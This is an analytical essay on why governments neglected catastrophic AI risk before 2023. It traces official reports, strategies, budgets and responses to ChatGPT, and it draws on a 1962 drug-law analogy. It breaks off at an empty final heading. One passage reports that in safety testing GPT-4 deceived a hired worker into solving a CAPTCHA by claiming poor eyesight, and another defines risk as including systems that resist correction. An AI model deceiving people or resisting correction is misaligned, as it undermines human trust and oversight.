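# What the 2023 policy turn reveals about why governments had ignored catastrophic AI risk

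## The 2023 turn and the rival explanations of what came before

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Someone could misuse a capable system, for example to design a pathogen. A system that people depend on for something vital could fail by accident. Or a system could pursue ends that its makers never intended and resist correction. Existential risk is the subset that threatens human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, so a disaster that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential. Neither term covers the harms that take up most of AI policy, such as biased hiring software or lost privacy, however serious those are.

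Researchers had written about catastrophic AI risk for decades, but governments had given it a low priority. Then, within about a year, several governments changed course. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Eleven months later, the British prime minister hosted a summit on the dangers of "frontier AI", the British term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. By then, Britain and the United States had also announced the first two AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Here, "the 2023 turn" means the shift in official speech, staffing, money and rules between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2023, and "the earlier neglect" means the low priority that came before.

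| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | Company | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 22 March 2023 | Campaigners and scientists | An open letter asks AI laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months |
| 29 March 2023 | British government | A white paper proposes to leave AI to existing regulators, with no new law for the time being |
| 24 April 2023 | British government | Ministers announce £100 million for a taskforce on general-purpose models |
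| 1 May 2023 | Scientist | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explains that he has left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers |
| 16 May 2023 | Company | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asks a US Senate subcommittee for licensing of powerful models |
| 30 May 2023 | Scientists and company heads | A one-sentence statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
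| 7 June 2023 | British government | Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 13 July 2023 | Chinese government | Regulators publish interim rules for public generative AI services |
| 21 July 2023 | US government | The White House announces voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies |
| 30 October 2023 | US government | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results |
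| 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | The Bletchley summit produces a joint declaration; Britain launches its AI safety institute and the United States announces its own |
| 8 December 2023 | European Union | Negotiators reach a political deal on the AI Act |

The British rows show why the order of events matters. Four months after ChatGPT's release, ministers were still proposing light-touch regulation. Sunak announced the summit ten weeks later. Hinton's departure, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement all fall within those ten weeks, which makes them obvious candidate causes. But white papers take months to draft, so some of the change in policy may only be a delayed response to what officials had already seen.

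### Nine explanations of the neglect

People have offered many reasons why governments ignored the risk. Before 2023 it was very hard to choose between them, because all the suspected causes were present at once. Once the neglect ended, each explanation implied something about what else should have changed.

The *evidence explanation* is that governments neglected the risk because they had seen no system that made it look real or near. If so, concern should have risen soon after officials tried ChatGPT and GPT-4, and in every government whose officials could try them.

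The *expert explanation* is that governments ignored catastrophic AI risk mainly because most leading AI scientists had not endorsed the concern. If this is right, governments should have acted after the endorsements of spring 2023, and because of them. A government that acted earlier would count against this explanation, as would one that listened to the scientists and did nothing.

According to the *ridicule explanation*, officials were privately worried about catastrophic AI risk but feared sounding like science fiction. If so, once respectable people spoke publicly of "extinction" in May 2023, officials should have started saying in public what they had been saying in private. The explanation fails if records from before the turn show that officials had never thought about the risk.

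Two explanations concern the machinery of government. The *levers explanation* is that governments ignored the risk because nobody could name a workable policy instrument, such as a law, a reporting duty or a public body. If so, new proposals such as the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule, should have matured shortly before governments acted. The explanation is weaker if the proposals had existed for years, or if ministers declared their concern first and looked for measures later. The *ownership explanation* is that no minister or department was responsible for the risk. On this account, new offices should have come before the new concern, and concern should have come faster where somebody was already responsible. If a prime minister gave a worried speech and then set up an office, the office resulted from the concern and is not evidence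 of what caused it.

Other explanations place the cause outside government. The *industry explanation* is that companies had steered officials towards voluntary ethics and light rules. If so, the companies should have changed their advice in 2023, and governments should have followed it. Companies' public requests for regulation are weak evidence of such a change, since a company can ask for rules in general while fighting each particular one. A government that acted over the companies' objections would be evidence against the explanation. The *opinion explanation* is that voters did not ask for action. If so, 2023 should have brought a jump in salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, not what they think about it. Polls showing that voters had long been worried, or that they still ranked AI near the bottom while ministers gathered at Bletchley, would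 be evidence against this explanation.

According to the *advocacy explanation*, governments ignored catastrophic AI risk because the people worried about it kept away from government, leaving advocates on bias and rights to set the agenda. If this is right, those people should have first appeared as advisers, funders and drafters in 2023, and the governments they reached should have changed policy the most. The explanation would be weakened if they had already spent a decade trying to influence governments, or if governments they never reached changed policy just as much.

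Finally, the *rivalry explanation* is that governments saw AI as a race for growth and power, in which acting on warnings could put them behind. If so, either the race should have eased in 2023 or governments should have found a way to address the danger without slowing down.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The rivalry with China had hardly eased in October 2023, when the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced chips to China and Biden signed his executive order on AI. Because the rivalry continued, it cannot by itself explain the change in policy. If governments acted on catastrophic risk despite it, rivalry alone was not enough to prevent action.

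New systems, the involvement of famous scientists and company heads, and heavy press coverage all came between November 2022 and June 2023, so comparing one country before and after cannot separate their effects. Timing helps, because a cause has to come before its effect, and so do differences between countries. The governments in London, Washington and Brussels encountered ChatGPT within days of each other, but they differed in who advised ministers, which department was in charge and what laws were already on the way (the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021). Similar responses would suggest a shared cause, while different responses would suggest local ones. This method is rough because there are only a handful of governments and they watched one another, so a change in one capital may have helped cause the change in the next.

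The first rule is also unreliable because an alarm can get a government past an obstacle without removing it. The obstacle then looks unchanged, and a careless analyst would conclude that it never mattered.

### Policy windows and focusing events

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, built the best-known model of such moments in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), working from interviews with people in health and transport policy. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarizes the model as three streams of activity that run side by side. The problem stream consists of issues competing for officials' attention, the policy stream of ideas and possible solutions, and the political stream of such things as the national mood. A policy window is a short period in which someone can join the three. According to Cairney and Zahariadis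 (2016), most windows close before anyone has used them, and attention moves on so fast that a solution usually has to exist before the problem becomes prominent. Some participants later said that the 2023 window was too small. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge that scholars who use the model's vocabulary often mean different things by the same words. The model is still useful for understanding the earlier neglect, because it implies that a single missing stream is enough to keep an issue off the agenda. Several of the nine explanations could therefore be true of the years before 2023 together, and removing any one of them might have achieved nothing.

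Kingdon also wrote of focusing events, which push an issue up the official agenda when ordinary indicators have failed to. These could be a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, considers this too broad and would limit the term to sudden events at a definite time and place. His own earlier definition required a rare and harmful event that affects a particular community and that officials and the public learn of simultaneously. ChatGPT's release does not meet that definition because, although it was sudden and widely known, it was not a disaster and had no victims. It is much closer to Kingdon's symbol, and Kingdon thought symbols mostly reinforce what people already vaguely sense. If he was right, there should have been some unease about AI in governments before November 2022.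 According to Birkland, even real disasters do not make policy by themselves, though they can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend.

### How a stalled drug bill became law in 1962

The American drug law of 1962 is an example of alarm overcoming an obstacle without removing it. Estes Kefauver, a senator from Tennessee, opened hearings on the pharmaceutical industry in 1959. He started with patents and high prices, and other problems came out as the hearings went on, according to a history by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines in the United States. His main remedies were meant to increase competition. One would have let any firm make a patented drug after three years in return for royalties. According to the medical news site MDedge, the industry fought back, and legislation of any kind seemed doomed.

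By the late 1950s the sedative thalidomide was on sale in 46 countries. Many doctors recommended it for morning sickness, and it caused severe defects in more than 10,000 babies. It never reached American pharmacies, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the manufacturer for more proof that it was safe in pregnancy. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* recounts that in July 1962 Kefauver himself took the story to the press to revive his bill. Americans learned that the manufacturer had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients in loosely supervised trials. Kefauver had spent three years on the subject, but less than three months after the story broke, both houses of Congress had passed the law unanimously and President Kennedy had signed it, on 10 October. Richard McFadyen,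 the historian who conducted the interview published as the National Library of Medicine's *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974), thought that without thalidomide there would probably have been no law.

But Congress had deleted most of Kefauver's pricing amendments, and *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, describes the final act as a significantly revised bill about safety and efficacy. The thalidomide alarm was about dangerous medicines, and the parts of the bill that dealt with them passed. The alarm had no bearing on prices, and Kefauver lost on those, much as he had been losing since 1959. The industry's opposition is a natural explanation for that defeat, but it is an inference. Time's *Medicine* (1962) reported that his plans for controlling the industry had won little support in Congress, and some members may have disliked them without being lobbied.

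The law's best-known novelty was that manufacturers had to prove a drug effective as well as safe. That rule would not have prevented the thalidomide disaster, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. The law of 1938 already required safety, and Kelsey had used it to keep the drug off the market. The new controls on clinical trials were a more direct response. The efficacy rule was included because people had already prepared it. Ellenbogen, the government lawyer who drafted most of his department's drug bills, told McFadyen that officials had been considering changes to the rules on new drugs long before Kefauver proposed any, and had aired their ideas at his hearings. This is an example of Kingdon's policy stream, in which people develop solutions before a problem creates the chance to adopt them.

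The industry's opposition probably held the bill back until thalidomide, and it may well have shaped what was left of the bill afterwards. Yet the simple test, applied in 1963, would have wrongly ruled out that opposition as a cause of the delay, because the industry opposed reform both in 1961, when there was no law, and in 1962, when there was one.

This mistake is easiest to make with the industry and rivalry explanations, because the obstacles they describe could easily have outlasted the alarm of 2023. Any such obstacle should show up in the details of what governments did. If it persisted, we would expect measures to have stayed voluntary where binding ones were available, the proposals that cost companies or national champions most to have been dropped, and open resistance to have returned once attention faded. The drug reformers' alarm rested on thousands of injured children, while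 the 2023 alarm rested on forecasts, which are easier to dismiss. Obstacles that survived the turn therefore had a better chance of stopping policy again than the drug companies had after 1962.

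## What governments said and did about catastrophic AI risk before 2023

All nine explanations assume that governments neglected catastrophic AI risk. But "governments ignored the risk" could mean that officials had never heard of it, that they had heard of it and thought it silly, or that they took it seriously on paper and then did nothing. These failures probably have different causes.

Four measures help to separate what governments said from what they did: whether they mentioned the risk in an official text, gave anyone the job of dealing with it, spent money on it, or changed any rules. Mentioning the risk takes by far the least effort. Most of the evidence comes from seven texts from 2016 to 2022. People remember these texts because they touch on the subject at all, so they make governments look more attentive than a typical set of AI policy papers would.

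### What officials wrote

The White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) in October 2016, three months before Barack Obama left office and more than six years before the scientists' extinction statement of May 2023. The council coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Its AI subcommittee wrote the report after five public workshops. One passage describes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems until machines far surpass people. Humans might then be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst".

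The officials concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". They reasoned that in the near and medium term the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and pay for research on more capable ones. This argument holds if general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, is a long way off. It fails if general AI is close, because some measures, such as making developers report their largest training runs, are hardly worth the trouble unless the fears are justified.

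A lot therefore depended on the timeline. In the covering letter, Obama's science adviser and his chief technology officer called it "very unlikely" that machines would match human general intelligence within 20 years. The council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. Yet the same report cites a survey of AI researchers in which half gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040, 24 years later. The officials described such predictions as highly uncertain. That was fair, but it is hard to justify "very unlikely" on the basis of that uncertainty.

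Obama himself was a little more open to the idea. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by a Californian non-profit that had long warned about superintelligence, includes his remarks to the magazine Wired. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, but he saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence coming. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected to the White House's comparison of AI with mobile computing. He suspected that clever people had understated the matter to avoid alarming the public, but the White House report raises human extinction, which seems to count against that explanation.

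Members of the European Parliament were vaguer in their resolution of February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which opens with Frankenstein's monster and the golem of Prague. In one recital, a clause that gives the reasons for a resolution, MEPs accepted that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". They also wanted humans to have control over intelligent machines at all times. Another version of the text goes much further. It puts the overtaking of human intellect within a few decades and warns of a challenge to "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps to the survival of the species. MEPs did not adopt those words, perhaps because they were embarrassed or doubted the dates.

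Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, came closest to mocking the risk. In *PM speech to the UN General Assembly* (Johnson, 2019), delivered in September 2019, he asked whether AI would mean helpful robots caring for the old or "pink eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". He then mentioned limbless chickens, rejected "anti-scientific pessimism" and declared himself profoundly optimistic. Yet much of the speech is about surveillance, censorship and algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage, and he observed near the start that humans might not control digital tools as they had controlled earlier inventions. He was willing to frighten the General Assembly about data, but he treated extinction as a joke.

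Two years later his own government made the plainest statement of the period. The UK's *National AI Strategy* (2021) said the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. "Non-aligned" here means pursuing ends that people do not want. The strategy acknowledged that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "may seem like a science fiction concept", but said concern about it was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". It also said the government's "first focus" was on systems that already existed.

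People who had worried about the risk for years were pleasantly surprised. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion titled *UK's new 10-year National AI Strategy, released today*, one commenter was impressed by the input the government had evidently received and added that it was "not something I was expecting". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI catastrophe a top priority.

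The other three texts address the risk only indirectly. The US National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, delivered its final report in March 2021. The report is mostly about keeping ahead of China. The closest it comes to discussing catastrophe is advising the government to affirm its existing policy that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. In September 2021, a committee advising China's science ministry issued ethical norms for AI, which require that AI always remain under human control. The norms cover all kinds of AI, so this could refer to preventing a runaway superintelligence or to letting customers opt out of talking to a chatbot. In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. It covers pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes,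 sudden climate change and threats from emerging technologies, and AI falls only under the last of these. Senators had introduced the bill months before ChatGPT's release, so it was not a response to ChatGPT.

### Who got the job

The Obama report did ask the AI subcommittee to monitor developments and report regularly to senior officials, especially about milestones on the way to general AI. It also recommended watching progress abroad and having companies tell the government when a milestone was near. Officials had asked researchers what such milestones might look like, and the technical challenge researchers mentioned most often was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to others. The report's example was a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then learn more quickly to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

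By 2020 large language models could do roughly this, with less extra training than the officials had imagined. The US government had therefore described a warning sign four years before it appeared and named a committee to watch for it. If the committee had kept its list up to date, senior officials should have heard something well before ChatGPT. But the administration that asked for the reports left office in late January 2017, and the White House's only published follow-up before then dealt with automation and jobs. Under Donald Trump, the official web page *Artificial Intelligence for the American People* presented AI as a matter of American leadership, growing industries and national security.

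Congress took some interest. In 2018 the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held a hearing on artificial general intelligence, with Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, among the witnesses. Members wanted to explore the technology's "game-changing potential and implications". But a hearing by itself does not make anyone responsible for dealing with an issue.

MEPs asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to consider creating an agency for robotics and AI with a proper budget, regulators and outside experts. The vote was 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, and the Commission could refuse if it gave its reasons, according to EU Reporter's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2017). One reply to the resolution, reported in The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, called for an ethical approach based on EU values and pointed out that laws on machinery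 and product safety already applied to robots. By the end of 2022 the EU had no such agency. If it had created one, the agency would have spent most of its time on liability, safety standards and ethics, because nearly all of the resolution is about those subjects.

Britain is the best test case, because ministers made dated promises and then published a progress report. The last two of the ten actions in the 2021 strategy's governance chapter dealt with long-term safety and catastrophic risk. Action 9 put the Office for AI, a unit set up a few years earlier to run AI policy, in charge of coordinating work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks. Action 10 was to work with the security services, the military and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent "catastrophic risks". Ministers also promised to set up teams within six months to look for emerging developments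 and make the government more aware of AI safety.

The progress report came ten months later, in July 2022, as the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2022), subtitled *AI Action Plan*. It lists results on most of the ten actions, including a plan for a market in AI auditing, a pilot hub for technical standards, a standard for openness about government algorithms and a Ministry of Defence statement on its use of AI. It does not mention AGI, catastrophic risk, long-term safety or the horizon-scanning teams, which were by then four months overdue. Officials may have been working on these things out of public view, as one might expect where the security services are involved. The report also omits action 8, an update of ethics guidance for public servants, so the catastrophic items were not the only ones missing. Still, ministers had good reason to list whatever they had done, and the report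 even includes a crop map of England.

On the same day, the government published a policy paper asking regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, quotes this and says the 2021 strategy focused mainly on bias, opaque decisions and lost jobs, leaving catastrophic dangers to the end. A regulator who read the strategy and the policy paper in the summer of 2022 would have had little reason to spend time on AGI. Political turmoil then disrupted policymaking. Johnson resigned that summer, and his successor, Liz Truss, lasted 49 days.

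### Where the money and the laws went

Governments were willing to fund AI in general. The National Science and Technology Council estimated that the US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified research into AI-related technology in 2015, and it heard calls for much more. Jason Furman, Obama's chief economist, said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it.

According to Britain's 2021 AI strategy, the government had invested more than £2.3 billion in AI since 2014. The strategy gives amounts for items totalling about £1.2 billion, including £250 million for the health service's AI laboratory, £250 million for connected and self-driving vehicles and over £372 million for British AI companies. None of these items is for long-term safety. Some of the remainder may have paid for relevant research, but the strategy does not list any. The largest sum in the governance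 chapter of the 2022 progress report is £8.5 million for research on AI ethics and regulation, which ministers called the country's first major programme of its kind. Nine months later, the government gave the taskforce on general-purpose models an initial £100 million.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes a decade of British policy in which ministers wanted above all to do well in an "AI arms race" and measured success in start-ups, private investment and citations of research papers. The essay divides the years after 2010 into four periods and places a "pivot to 'AI safety'" only in 2023. It criticises Britain for lacking a proper industrial policy, so its account of ministers' priorities does not depend on any view about whether governments should have feared AGI.

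Governments also regulated technology to address other problems. The EU passed its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and its draft AI Act classified AI systems by their use. China made binding rules on personal data and recommendation algorithms. American officials wrote rules for small drones in 2016 and guidance for self-driving cars a few weeks later. Britain took powers to block foreign takeovers of AI companies on security grounds, which its 2021 AI strategy presents as a way to deal with a few worrying actors. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. None of these measures required anyone training a very capable model to test it for dangerous capabilities or tell a government about it.

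The closest thing to a rule change concerned nuclear weapons. In its October 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to use them, much as the commission on AI had advised. The commitment bears directly on catastrophic risk, but it described existing practice and affected no AI company.

| Government and date | Was the risk mentioned? | Did anyone get the job? | Was money spent on it? | Did a rule change? |
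|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2016 | Yes, up to extinction, with advice that it should hardly affect policy | A subcommittee, to watch for milestones | None announced | No |
| European Parliament, February 2017 | Faintly: AI might one day surpass human intellect | No, though MEPs asked for an agency | None announced, though MEPs asked for research | No |
| Britain, September 2019 | As a joke | No | No | No |
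| United States, March 2021 | Only for nuclear weapons | No | None announced | The Pentagon restated existing practice |
| Britain, September 2021 | Yes, plainly | The Office for AI | None announced | No |
| China, September 2021 | Indirectly, as a need for human control | No | None announced | No, the norms were not binding |
| United States, December 2022 | Yes, under "emerging technologies" | The homeland security secretary and the head of the emergency agency | For an assessment | A duty on government to assess the risk, none on companies |

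### Acknowledged and left alone

The table shows that governments knew about the risk, at least in Washington and London, but their attitudes differed. Johnson's speech dismissed it. The Obama report set out a reasoned decision to wait, with a way to notice if the wait had gone on too long. Britain's 2021 strategy is the clearest case of acknowledgement without action, since ministers called the risk serious, gave an office the task and had nothing to report ten months later. Governments neglected the risk in this period, but "ignored" is a little too strong.

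The risk appeared in a White House report and in a strategy presented to the British Parliament, which is evidence against the explanation that officials feared ridicule too much to raise it. A weaker version of that explanation is still plausible. In the 2021 strategy, the discussion of AGI comes with an apology for sounding like science fiction, and the ministers' foreword, which is about growth and being a "global AI superpower", does not mention the risk. Officials could write about AGI near the back of a long document, but they may have found it harder to ask the Treasury for money to address it.

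The advocacy explanation is also somewhat weakened, because some people who feared catastrophe had engaged with government. Dario Amodei, the first author of a well-known paper on accidents in AI systems and later a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at one of the White House workshops in 2016, and the report quotes his paper at length. MIRI made a submission, and the report cites one of its papers. Although these people were heard, they do not seem to have had a lasting presence inside government before 2023.

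This record fits fairly well with the view that evidence and expert opinion shaped how governments treated the risk. The council's case for waiting depended on general AI being far off, a judgement it openly based on what experts thought. New systems and a change of mind among famous scientists should have upset that judgement. Britain fits this explanation less well. Ministers there had accepted in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, that the concern was legitimate, but no action followed. Believing that a risk deserved attention was evidently not enough, at least while it seemed distant.

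A lack of policy levers only partly explains why governments did so little. Nearly all the British promises were to assess, monitor, understand or coordinate, which is what officials promise when they do not know what to do. But some workable measures were already available. The US government had a monitoring scheme in 2016, and a House of Lords committee raised the idea of an international summit in 2018, five years before Bletchley. Governments could have done either without inventing anything new, if somebody had wanted to.

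The remaining explanation, that nobody in government was responsible for catastrophic AI risk, is too simple for Britain. From September 2021 an office did have that responsibility, but it also had to deliver a ten-year plan to make the country an AI superpower. The rivalry explanation also fits these facts. The growth side of the plan had budgets, deadlines and a foreword signed by two cabinet ministers, while catastrophic risk had one action in a list of ten, with a deadline of "12 months and beyond".

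## The release of ChatGPT and the first official responses

Britain's Office for AI had been responsible for assessing long-term AI risk for fourteen months when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chatbot ran on a refined descendant of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had announced in 2020. GPT-3 could already write essays, translate and produce short computer programs from a plain request, so specialists learned little from ChatGPT about what such models could do. If the evidence explanation is right, officials must have learned much more from it than specialists did.

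### What was new to officials

For about its first year and a half, GPT-3 was open only to people who had joined a waiting list, and OpenAI sold it as a tool for programmers. ChatGPT was free and worked like a messaging app. A minister could ask it about his own department's business and judge the answer himself, though nobody knows how many ministers tried it privately. In January 2023 Jake Auchincloss, a congressman from Massachusetts, gave a speech on the House floor that ChatGPT had written, and Ted Lieu of California had it draft a resolution urging Congress to pay attention to AI.

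ChatGPT gained a million users within five days of its release, according to OpenAI, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Schools had not needed policies on GPT-3, but at the start of that month New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school networks because it was worried about the tool's effect on learning and the accuracy of its answers.

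People could also see how general the system was, since the same program wrote sonnets and explained tax rules, with mistakes in both. GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, showed how quickly these systems were improving. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated American bar exam, where the model behind ChatGPT had scored around the bottom tenth. The White House's 2016 argument for waiting had depended on general AI being decades away, and the two scores gave officials some reason to doubt that.

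But none of this showed a machine escaping control or helping anyone commit mass murder. To see a good chatbot as a sign of catastrophic risk, an official also had to believe that progress would continue and that a far more capable model would be dangerous as well as more useful. There was a little direct evidence of danger in a safety document for GPT-4, in which OpenAI described how outside testers had checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. It could not, but in one exercise it got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots off websites, by claiming to have poor eyesight. Officials could have read about this in March 2023, but they would not have learned it by using the product.

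### London: growth, and one clause on existential risk

Jeremy Hunt, the British chancellor, presented his budget the day after GPT-4 came out. In his *Spring Budget 2023 speech* (Hunt, 2023), he promised a "sandbox" to help AI companies bring new products to market faster, clearer intellectual property rules so that they could obtain the material they needed, about £900 million for computing, and a £1 million prize every year for ten years. He mentioned no harms from AI. The trade association techUK, in *Spring Budget 2023* (2023), quoted him as saying that ChatGPT and Google's rival Bard had shown the "powerful potential" of such models, but the line is missing from the published speech. Whether or not he said it, the quotation presents ChatGPT as a commercial opportunity. A commentator in The Conversation (2023) thought the budget showed a desire to join in developing large language models.

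The UK government's white paper of 29 March, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), is a better test than a budget for growth, because ministers set out to list the risks there. Their illustrative examples were deepfake pornography, a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity, biased lending, home devices that record conversations, disinformation, and phishing attacks by unskilled hackers.

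Catastrophe comes up in a box about a proposed central risk-monitoring unit, whose tasks would include watching for "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence and risks to biosecurity. Ministers added immediately afterwards that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk. A researcher quoted by CSER, Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, found the clause on high-impact risks encouraging. But it went little further than the 2021 strategy, so ChatGPT is a poor explanation for it.

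Ministers gave language models much more space, writing that the models had developed beyond expectations and that no single regulator was likely to cover them. They still concluded that specific rules would be "premature" and could stifle innovation. Existing regulators would apply five general principles instead.

Yet the same passage sketches a workable rule. The government could monitor the computation that developers use to train a model, and the law could require them to report models over a certain size. Ministers thought computation much easier to assess than data or talent, though less informative if open-source development spread, and they asked the public for views. This was effectively a compute threshold, described seven months before Biden's executive order. It counts against the levers explanation, because ministers had a measure on paper but seem to have lacked a reason to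 use it.

The white paper also mentions a new taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. Hayward (2023) recalls in a June New Statesman article, *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, that when ministers announced the taskforce's funding on 24 April, the press release was less about safety than about building models to spur economic growth.

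### Rome, Beijing and Washington

Italy's data protection authority was much blunter, and on 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, set out the authority's reasons: OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, it had no proper legal basis for training on that data, ChatGPT sometimes got facts about people wrong, and nothing prevented children under 13 from using it.

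According to Chiara (2025), a legal scholar at Bologna, the inquiry followed press reports of a data breach on 20 March, when a bug let users see the titles of other people's conversations. The authority had let nearly four months pass after ChatGPT's release, then acted within ten days of the breach. Its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, including privacy notices, tools for correcting or deleting personal data, an age check, and an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. Most were due by 30 April, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

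The Italian authority enforces privacy law, so even if its members had been worried about extinction, they would have had no legal provision to cite. The episode is better evidence of how fast officials can move when a harm falls under a law they already enforce than of Italy's considered view of AI.

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but Chinese companies quickly built rivals. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot on 16 March. Alibaba unveiled its own model on 11 April, the same day that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. Under the draft, output had to reflect "core socialist values" and must not subvert state power or undermine national unity. Providers also had to prevent discrimination, keep content accurate, respect intellectual property and privacy, and stop users from becoming addicted. They needed a security assessment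 before launch, but Chinese regulators had devised it for online services able to sway public opinion, and it did not address loss of control over AI systems.

Early statements in Washington were scattered. On 26 January the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, published a voluntary guide to managing AI risk. One passage advises organisations to safely halt development where catastrophic risks are present. The agency had been working on the guide since 2021, so ChatGPT had little to do with it. In late March Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, posted that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry and that "we aren't ready" for what was coming. AI researchers publicly told him that he had misunderstood the technology, a response that roughly fits the ridicule explanation.

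President Biden met his science advisers on 4 April. He spoke of possible risks to society, the economy and national security, and said companies should make sure their products were safe before releasing them. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he replied that it remained to be seen but that it could be. The open letter calling for a pause had come out less than two weeks earlier, so the release of ChatGPT may not fully explain even these remarks. On 25 April four federal agencies promised to enforce existing laws against discrimination and bias in automated systems.

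| Date in 2023 | Response | Days after ChatGPT's release | Harms named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March | British budget speech | 105 | None |
| 29 March | British white paper | 119 | Injury, damage to mental health, bias, loss of privacy, disinformation, cyberattacks; existential risk in one clause |
| 30 March | Italian data protection order | 120 | Unlawful use of personal data, inaccuracy, unsuitable answers to children |
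| 4 April | Biden's remarks to his science advisers | 125 | Unspecified risks to society, the economy and national security |
| 11 April | Chinese draft rules | 132 | Subversive or false content, discrimination, breaches of privacy and intellectual property |
| 25 April | Joint statement by four American agencies | 146 | Discrimination and bias |

The first major national responses came about 15 to 20 weeks after ChatGPT's release, and Sunak announced the safety summit 27 weeks after the release. In the meantime, as Kingdon's account of symbols would predict, each government treated ChatGPT as a case of something it already cared about, whether growth, privacy, control of information or civil rights.

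### Counting the attention

Legislators talked about AI more in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, an annual compilation of AI statistics, counted mentions of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the legislative proceedings of 80 countries. Mentions rose 74 per cent, from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023. Britain had the most in 2023, with 405, followed by the United States with 240. Based on the report's cumulative totals, the average over the previous seven years was about 155 a year in Britain and 90 in the United States, so both legislatures used the phrase more than two and a half times as often in 2023 as they had before.

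Those averages exaggerate the jump, because the numbers had been climbing for years. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that mentions in Congress and the British Parliament were still rising in 2020. The counts also depend a lot on method. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted each legislative session once, however often AI came up in it, and its total for 2023 fell to 1,557 in 75 places. Britain's cumulative total fell from 1,490 to 710 even though the new figure covers an extra year, presumably because British members had often mentioned AI several times in a session.

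The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI also rose, from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). According to the 2024 edition, members of Congress proposed 181 bills on AI in 2023, up from 88 the year before, but passed only one.

These are all yearly totals, so they combine reactions to a new chatbot in January with debates about the Bletchley summit in November. A search for "artificial intelligence" also counts a member who praises AI for cancer screening the same as one who fears extinction. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) separates these subjects in the Swedish press by sorting articles about AI by the kind of risk they discussed. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023. The increase was largest for short-term risks, such as racial bias in police facial recognition, and more modest for long-term ones, such as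 an existential threat from general AI. Most articles made no central argument about risk. Swedish newspapers are only indirect evidence of thinking in the British government, but the balance of their coverage was close to that of the official responses.

### Did officials only need more time?

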